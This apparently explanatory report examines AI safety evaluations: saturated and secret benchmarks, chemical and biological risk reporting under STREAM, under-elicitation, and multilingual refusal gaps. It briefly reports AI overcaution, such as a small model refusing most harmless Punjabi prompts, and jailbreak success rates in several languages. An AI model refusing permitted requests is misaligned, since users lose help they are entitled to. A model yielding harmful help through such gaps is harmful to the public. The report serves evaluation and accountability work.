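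If a sound test is saturated, with every model scoring 99%, the models may have mastered the task, and a developer can fairly report that. It becomes a problem when the developer presents the score as a sign that its model is especially capable or safe. For example, Kahn reports that Muse Spark, which Meta released a year after Llama 4, refused 98% of the requests in one bioweapons benchmark. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know what a model with weak safeguards would have scored.

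### When a low score looks like safety

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, so the developer benefits from a harder test.

Suppose a test asks a model to complete a ten-step task on its own and counts an attempt as a success only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed in about 3% of attempts, so it has a better than even chance of scoring zero in 20 attempts. But a person working with that model would have to fix only about three of the ten steps. And if an update raised its accuracy to 95% per step, its success rate would rise to about 60%. The developer could truthfully report a score of zero for a model that was already useful to an attacker and that could, after one update, complete the task alone in most attempts.

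An easier test would be more informative here, because failing the hardest version doesn't show how close the model came. If a model can't do even the first few steps with help, it almost certainly can't do all ten alone.

Low scores can also come from faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected working solutions. The tester may also have made too little effort to bring out the model's ability, a frequent concern with tests for chemical and biological risk. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when the top models are bunched together below the highest achievable score. They warn that stagnation may end when developers find better methods, as happened with models trained to reason step by step. Their index alone can't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it treats the best score so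 far as the ceiling.

Even the choice of hard questions can favour one model over another. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. A new model of equal ability will therefore score higher than those five. If a test for dangerous abilities were built the same way, the five would look safer than the new model.

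### Secret and proctored tests

Wohnig and colleagues propose testing AI models as schools and professional bodies test people, with secret questions and supervision. In their design, called PeerBench:

- The questions stay secret until the test begins.
- Every model takes the test in the same sealed computing environment, which logs all inputs and outputs.
- The organisers replace a fixed share of the questions after each round. They can publish the old ones but never use them for scoring again.
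- Before each test, the question writers register a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, so that others can later check that nobody changed them.

They intend this as an addition to open benchmarks, and they have built a prototype.

Such an exam would make it much harder to train a model on the questions, but only if the environment is really sealed. If the examiners send questions to a model running on its developer's servers, the developer can keep them, as developers on Chatbot Arena can already keep visitors' prompts.

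But keeping a test secret doesn't make it harder. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence, since their sample included only four private benchmarks, but the finding makes sense because models that can do a kind of task will also pass new examples of it. Esposito and Zhang add that replacement tests become more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write hard enough questions. They argue for public funding because private test makers will spend too little on replacements when most of the benefit goes to others.

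A secret test also requires trust in whoever runs it. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a private benchmark controls who may take it, what it contains and how it is scored. They propose spreading that power across a network of reviewers who check one another's questions. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions protected but making the procedures public and the governance independent. Both approaches would let outsiders check how the test works without seeing the live questions, though neither has a long record in AI testing.

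Supervising the test wouldn't remove the advantage of repeated attempts. A developer could enter 27 variants in a perfectly secure test and announce only the best result, unless the examiners published all 27 results or limited the number of entries. The result would apply only to the version tested, so buyers would still need something like Arena's written confirmation that the same version is on sale.

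## Reports on chemical and biological risk: what the published results leave out

Before releasing a new model, leading AI developers test whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They publish the results in system cards as evidence that release is acceptable. Outsiders can't safely check that conclusion by experiment, so they depend on how well the developer explains it.

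### From a test score to a release decision

A test score supports a decision to release a model only through a chain of reasoning:

1. The model gets a certain score, such as 55% on questions about failed laboratory experiments.
2. The score indicates how much practical help the model could give an attacker.
3. That amount of help is below a threshold in the developer's safety framework. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.
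4. The developer can therefore release the model with ordinary safeguards. Above the threshold, it would have to show that stronger safeguards contain the risk.

The second step is difficult because answering written questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. A low score on an easy written test is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which novices with some science education score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% has very probably not reached expert level, but one that scores above 60% needs further testing.

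### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it after seeing reports that omitted basic details, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
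| Relevance to the threat | The kind of attacker and ability the test is about, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested, the safeguards that were switched on, and the tools, prompts and computing time |
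| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How well humans did and who they were, or why a human comparison wouldn't work |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

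McCaslin and colleagues wanted to prevent superficial compliance, so they replaced vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask about the question writers' expertise instead of whether a report describes how the test was developed. But their standard, STREAM, grades only the reporting. A developer that uses an AI model to mark the answers can get full credit without checking the model's marks against a human's, if it briefly explains why it didn't. A report on a badly flawed test can therefore score well, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

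### What three detailed reports disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three discussed the results. They also sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published their reports.

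Taken together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight of them fully. But each developer's reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind usually published scores and some basic information about elicitation, but they left out different things. All three used versions of the same virology test, but only DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline.

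All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the developers published a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only factual recall.

An omission can also hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test. It had used a version with one correct answer per question, which may have been close to saturation. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed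 that advice. But a note on how the format might have affected the scores would have helped readers. OpenAI did clearly explain its changes to another test.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published strong results and then concluded, with little explanation, that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of its four biology tests and had done well on the fourth, which OpenAI said was reaching saturation. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

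Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic had warned in an earlier report that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said its models scored below the threshold on those tests but did not repeat the warning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of Stein-Perlman's argument because Reed and colleagues added the human experts' scores that DeepMind had left out. DeepMind concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, and published its results on six multiple-choice tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took the harder version of the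 virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

These scores clearly don't rule out that Gemini had the dangerous ability, but they don't establish it either, since a model can beat experts at multiple choice and still be a poor guide to laboratory work. DeepMind also mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful help, but did not publish the results. Those results may have justified its claim. Stein-Perlman was therefore right that the published results did not support the claim, but it could still be true.

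None of the three companies replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. OpenAI soon changed its approach, though not explicitly in response. In July 2025, it announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat a new product from the o3 family as High for biological and chemical risk. According to wording archived by ConductAtlas, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model crossed the threshold but was taking a precautionary approach.

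A developer that assumes its model is dangerous no longer needs test scores suggesting the model is safe, but it must show that its safeguards work. The July product could browse the web and run code, which may explain the stricter rating. But because OpenAI had never said what score would count as High, outsiders could not tell how much of the change came from the product's abilities and how much from greater caution.

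These omissions were probably not breaches. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to publish its reasoning for release decisions. It did not specify how much reasoning, so a sentence or two arguably keeps that promise. Meta provided even less. Stein-Perlman notes that the company said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results.

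### How weak elicitation lowers a score

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. When they don't, the result understates what the model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions on the invented test above but refuses half of those. It would score 40%, below the 60% mark, and the developer might rule out the dangerous ability. A user who found a way around the refusals could still get correct answers to 80% of the questions. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing.

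Missing tools have a similar effect, as does the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve such a model easily.

Stein-Perlman's clearest examples come from other kinds of tests:

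- Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable.
- DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow for multiple attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was not in fact dangerous, but that Meta's tests had not shown this.

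Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. Scoring a model on its best of several attempts is fairer in some fields than in others. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which is right. Counting the best of ten could therefore exaggerate the danger. A developer can reasonably choose either measure, but readers need to know which one it used.

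In August 2026, OpenAI said that it tests its models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound". Testing this way removes one cause of low scores, but the result is an upper bound only for the setup that OpenAI tried. Someone with better tools or prompts might get more out of the same model. OpenAI was more careful in its earlier o3 report, where it described its results as a lower bound.

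### What newer reports disclose

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers said about elicitation. It used the EU Code of Practice as a reference, which calls for state-of-the-art methods that match what potential attackers could do. It repeated the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with evidence up to June 3 and one more company. The table gives the main techniques that developers reported for chemical and biological tests, unless it says otherwise:

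| Developer | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: extended reasoning, tools, improved prompts, a helpful-only version | Claude Opus 4.7: extended reasoning, tools, a helpful-only version |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting, without saying which tests used them | GPT-5.5: tools, repeated attempts, reduced-refusal versions for outside researchers |
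| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: open-ended, multi-turn questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro: extended reasoning, multi-turn questions |
| Meta | Llama 4: none | Muse Spark: tools, repeated attempts, a helpful-only version |
| xAI | Grok 4: none | Grok 4.1: a version without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None | None |
| Mistral | Not included | None |

Meta and xAI improved from a very low base, but the table records only whether a developer mentioned a technique, not whether it chose good tools. Meta was unusually frank about running sensitive tests without external tools, and it told readers to treat the results as a lower bound.

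Some developers now publish more of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes a test built on 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions each. Twelve people with PhDs provided the baseline, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. OpenAI also said that the model fell below preset quantitative thresholds on the tests most relevant to "Critical", the level above High.

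Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help produce known weapons, so it applied stronger protections. It concluded that the model did not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons, partly because it had done worse than another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on two tasks. Stein-Perlman had objected to a similar argument in 2025. A model weaker than another may still be dangerous, so the comparison helps only if readers know that the stronger model was below the threshold.

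Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold, explaining that the model's information was often accurate and actionable but not complete enough at critical stages. It referred readers to a separate report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details. Under STREAM, information that appeared only in that separate report would earn no credit. DeepMind had also modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of tests, although it described the changes.

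None of the three companies reported a human uplift trial for these models. Such a trial compares how people perform a task with and without the model's help. It is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps, but it is slow. Anthropic had run trials with the previous Opus model, and an outside laboratory had tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and failed the other four companies.

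OpenAI has since made it easier to see which tests matter. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separately lists biology tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold, and tests included only for information. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

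OpenAI also gave outside testers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, so that refusals would not lower its scores. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes why testers need other versions too. An early version rarely refused the requests in one misuse test with the system's external filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

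### What is too dangerous to publish

Developers have good reason to leave some things out, because an attacker could use weapon-making steps or the prompts that got a model to provide them. Anthropic, for example, has promised to publish key information about its tests, but "not including sensitive details". Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable, and published questions can leak into training data.

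These concerns rarely justify complete silence. A developer can publish one question with the pathogen and procedure blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024. It can also describe its elicitation in general terms and show the details to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that the work followed good practice. STREAM gives full credit for this. California's SB 53 also allows redactions for public safety.

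Other details, such as the number of questions, are hard to justify keeping secret. Attackers gain nothing useful from that number, and readers need it to judge how far to trust the score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test based on 21 unpublished experimental results, in which the model estimates whether each experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI disclosed this sample size without revealing the experiments, so readers can calculate the uncertainty in a score. If a model were right in 14 of 21 independent cases, or 67%, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

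Publishing human baselines also adds little risk. A model's high score could draw attackers' attention to it, but a developer that publishes the score has already accepted that risk. Adding the experts' score mainly helps readers interpret the model's score. Reed and colleagues found the expert scores for Gemini's six tests in public papers, so DeepMind would have revealed nothing new by including them.

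The score that would have changed the decision is the most useful of these details, but developers also have the best reason to hesitate over publishing it. They may weigh many kinds of evidence, including expert judgement, and a fixed cut-off could be wrong or give them a target to tune the model towards. Reed and colleagues accept that rigid thresholds may be premature, but suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise it openly as they learn more.

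Readers also need to know when a threshold changes. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Without such notice, a reader who saw one model rated above the threshold and the next below it might attribute the difference to the model rather than to the new threshold.

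## Safety testing by language: which users the results describe

Most tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks are in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. People use the same models in many other languages, so a developer that reports a high refusal rate in English may know little about how its model responds to those users.

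### Why a result in English may not carry over

A language model learns from text, and there is far more text in English than in Somali or Telugu. Researchers call languages with plenty of text "high-resource" and the others "low-resource". A model may misinterpret a request in a low-resource language and fail to detect that it is harmful.

Developers teach models to refuse such requests in a later stage of training, and they do most of this in English too. Adding more languages at that stage may not be enough. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated one set of safety training data into several languages and trained a model on each. Training in high-resource languages made harmful answers less common, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement.

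The scoring can also go wrong. A test produces thousands of answers, so testers usually have another language model grade them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that these graders are inconsistent across languages and often overestimate performance in low-resource ones. A grader may therefore miss failures in the languages where the model is weakest.

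### What the government institutes found

Government AI safety institutes tested this together in early 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated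 prompts, which native speakers checked. An automated grader and human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

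English did not always score highest. On privacy, the two models scored about 8% and 14% lower in English than in their best other language. Canada's reviewers found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often answers were unacceptable. But they tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property, not on jailbreaking, where most of the other languages did worst. A table that listed Cantonese as "tested" would not show that omission.

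The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Grader and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. These errors inflate the score. If a grader wrongly accepts 15 of every 100 answers, a model that people would score at 75% gets 90%. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement even though it is a high-resource language, so developers can't assume that a grader is reliable in every language with plenty of text.

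The institutes were mainly trying out a method, and Vij and colleagues call the results indicative. The institutes ran the tests once per language, had few reviewers for most languages, and did not publish which model got which score. In July 2025 they published a follow-up exercise on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that it covered English and eight other languages and used two automated graders instead of one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that a search found no later joint exercise.

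### What research covers

Academic research has not filled the gap. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. Over those years, the lead of English-only papers over the rest grew from 5 to 83. About half of the papers on English did not name the language they studied, so readers could take the findings to apply to language models in general. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also found that English dominates work on benchmarks, training methods and attacks.

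Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when several reported that GPT-4 was much more likely to help with harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models in ten languages and concluded that safety training in English only partly carried over to other languages.

Some models still show very large gaps. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts each in English and Somali:

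| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

With 100 prompts, the margin of error is at most about ten points either way, far too small to explain these differences. But the models tested are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the leading developers' current models.

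Newer commercial models do better, at least in widely spoken languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on prompts in nine combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, and the model refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The differences between languages were minimal, and 97.84% of responses overall were harmless, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card. All of these languages have many speakers and plenty of text, so the results may not hold for languages with less text, such as Somali.

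In the largest of the recent studies, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models to 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected, but 22 of the 61 model configurations failed most often in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and only 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

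Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its responses, too few to explain the difference. A second set of prompts produced a similar pattern. With those prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, though they were not all the same configurations as with the first set.

The 22 are configurations, each a model at one randomness setting, and there were only 16 underlying models. All 16 Grok configurations were among the 22, so the reversal is mostly a finding about Grok and DeepSeek. Many of the models were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

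Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the possible causes of a failure, with a statistical model like those used for school exams:

log-odds of a safe answer = sharpness × [(model's general safety + its adjustment for the language) − (difficulty of the prompt + difficulty of the language + extra difficulty of that prompt in that language)]

"Sharpness" is how well a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The last term identifies prompts that are unexpectedly hard in a single language. Some of these were badly mistranslated, so their low scores reflected a faulty test. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that term, so better translation would fix a few bad prompts but not the general problem.

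The choice of grader can also change the size of the measured gap between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared refusals in ten African languages with refusals of the same prompts in English. A baseline grader found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, while a purpose-built grader found more, possibly because it could process longer answers in full. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that automated graders typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but notably less often in Igbo. A developer can check its grader by having native speakers grade a sample. Zhang and colleagues did so for 300 responses, partly relying on machine translation, and found 93–97% agreement on whether an answer was safe.

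Models can also fail by refusing too much. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A developer that tested only harmful requests would miss this problem and could report an excellent refusal rate. The problem was much smaller in *HealMed* (2026), which asked medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined eight of the 400 questions in Zulu (2%), and the newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall.

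Refusal tests also do not measure other differences in how a model behaves across languages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and is more inclined to question a user's assumptions in English and Russian. These differences could matter to someone who asks for advice based on a false belief.

### How the mix of test items changes the score

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 70% in a second language. Its overall score depends on how many test items are in each:

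| Test items in English | Overall refusal score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 84.5% |
| 0% | 70.0% |

A developer that writes 90% of its test items in English can truthfully report a refusal rate of 96.1%. If its users are split evenly between the two languages, and ask for harmful things equally often in both, the model refuses 84.5% of their harmful requests. A reader of the report would expect about 4 harmful requests in 100 to get through, but between 15 and 16 do.

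New York's pooled hiring audits have the same weakness, but here the developer chooses the weights directly. The weights also affect the developer's incentive to fix problems. If the developer raises the second language from 70% to 90%, its reported score rises by only two points, to 98.1%, although the rate across its users rises by ten. Dropping the second language from the test instead would raise the score by 2.9 points without improving the model.

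Weighting the items by user numbers would give a fair average, but speakers of the second language still couldn't learn their own risk from it. For deliberate misuse, the lower rate is the relevant one, because someone who wants harmful help doesn't have to use the language most users speak. Publishing the two rates separately, with the number of items behind each, solves both problems.

### What rules and system cards disclose

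Rules more often require developers to list the languages a model supports than to report how safe it is in each. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer's report to state "the languages supported" but does not require results for each language.

Developers list the languages in which they expect a model to work, but these lists don't show whether the model will refuse harmful requests in those languages, and they may omit languages that people use anyway. English was the only officially supported language for one of the two models in the institutes' exercise, but the model could answer in others. If a law required safety results for every supported language, a developer could test fewer languages by shortening its list, without changing the model.

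System cards vary in how much they report about language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Claude as multilingual and notes that "Output quality varies by language." Its contents list two multilingual tests under capabilities, but no heading in the safety chapters mentions language. In its shorter public summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in an elections test, but does not say which languages the requests were in. The seven-language test of Mythos Preview shows that the company can provide more detail than this.

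Yong and colleagues reviewed 20 technical reports on models that their developers presented as multilingual. Only five of the reports described any multilingual safety work.

In February 2026, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed a pledge at a summit in New Delhi that covers multilingual evaluation (Telecomlive, *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). The pledge is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward but warn that it could become a "box-checking exercise". A company could translate a general knowledge quiz into two more languages, publish the average score and say it had evaluated its model multilingually. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results periodically and let independent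 researchers run their own tests.

### What testing more languages would cost

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can test 7,000 languages, and that good test material is scarce even for widely spoken ones. Translating an English test is the cheapest option, but it can leave out topics that matter locally. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A translated American health test might contain no questions about it.

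Translation can also make a test item meaningless. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts were no longer requests for anything illegal. Machine translation into Cantonese kept introducing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily.

The difficulty is greatest for weapons-related tests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing in each language requires people who are both fluent in it and expert in a field such as biology or cyber security. Each extra translator or translation service could leak dangerous material, and export controls may limit who can see it. These obstacles are serious, but the developers who face them are the Forum's members and have an interest in stressing them.

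Ordinary refusal tests are much cheaper. Putting a full set of 699 prompts to two models produces about 1,400 answers. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, reading the answers in one language takes about 47 hours. The prompts also have to be translated, and a second reviewer has to check the first. Cost might justify a large AI company leaving out hundreds of languages, but it hardly justifies leaving out the ten or twenty that most of its users speak.

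### How to choose the languages

Choosing which languages to test by number of users covers the most people for a given budget, and the results describe the typical user well. But the developer holds the usage data, so outsiders can't easily check the choice. This method also permanently neglects languages with few users, including those whose speakers gave up on the product because it worked badly.

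Testers can also choose the languages where they expect the model to be weakest. This is a sensible way to look for serious failures, and the Forum recommends broader coverage for tests of deliberate attacks than for tests of ordinary use. But these expectations can be wrong. A tester who assumed that low-resource languages were always the weakest would have missed Grok's failures in English and the privacy failures in the institutes' exercise. Measurements of how well AI serves a language are also uncertain. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) combines evidence on training data, benchmark scores and national policy to guide which languages safety benchmarks should include, but it cautions that the result depends heavily on the method used to identify languages in text.

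A developer can't prepare for particular test languages if someone else picks them at random after the model is finished. But a small sample can miss every language in which the model is unsafe. If a model supports 100 languages and is unsafe in ten of them, a random sample of five will miss all ten about 58% of the time, and a sample of 20 will do so about 10% of the time.

The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety check for low-resource ones. It also recommends reporting results by language and type of harm, along with how much graders disagreed, instead of a single aggregate score. It considers both number of speakers and likely threats in setting priorities, but lets the developer decide which tier each language belongs in.

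A stronger rule would require testing in English, in the other languages with the largest shares of users, and in several more that a regulator or outside evaluator picks at random for each release. The developer could still run extra tests wherever it expected trouble. Testing the randomly chosen languages would take little work if it used a short refusal test, and a weak result could lead to a fuller test in that language before release.

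## Tests that come before the final model or reports that come after release: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a test in every major language applies only to the version of the model that the testers had. Developers keep changing a model during testing and after release, so the published results may describe a version that nobody outside the company has used. The results may also come out weeks after the launch, too late for the first users.

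### Where a test stops describing the product

A release typically goes through these stages, which often overlap:

| Stage | What the developer does | How test results can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Saves a version of the model and gives it to testers | The results describe only this version |
| Further training | Keeps training the model while the tests run | The final model may be more capable, or refuse less |
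| Safeguards | Adds filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message) | Tests run without these describe the model but not the product |
| Launch | Opens the model to the public | The results may be accurate but still unpublished |
| Updates | Replaces the model with a retrained version, often under the same name | Readers may assume that the old results still apply |
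| New tools | Lets the model browse the web, run code or remember past conversations | A model that could only give advice can now act on it |

In some of its older system cards, OpenAI named the checkpoints it had tested. The *Scope of testing* section of the o1 card lists a "near-final" checkpoint and the version released on December 5, 2024. The later version was better at following instructions and formatting its answers. OpenAI considered these improvements incremental, since the base model was the same, and decided that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied.

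OpenAI may well have been right, but better instruction-following can matter a lot on a long task, where small gains at each step multiply. Readers would need both versions' scores on at least a few of the same tests to check OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* also names a near-final checkpoint, and warns that results for the production model may vary with its final parameters, system prompt and other factors. The warning is honest but doesn't indicate how large the difference might be.

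Sometimes the tested version is stronger than the released one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that the foundation later called the public o3 "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Testing a stronger version than the public will get is the cautious choice when looking for dangerous abilities, but in a performance benchmark it makes the product look better than it is.

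### The dispute over shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, described the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers of o3 had days, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests and some of its dangers emerged only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

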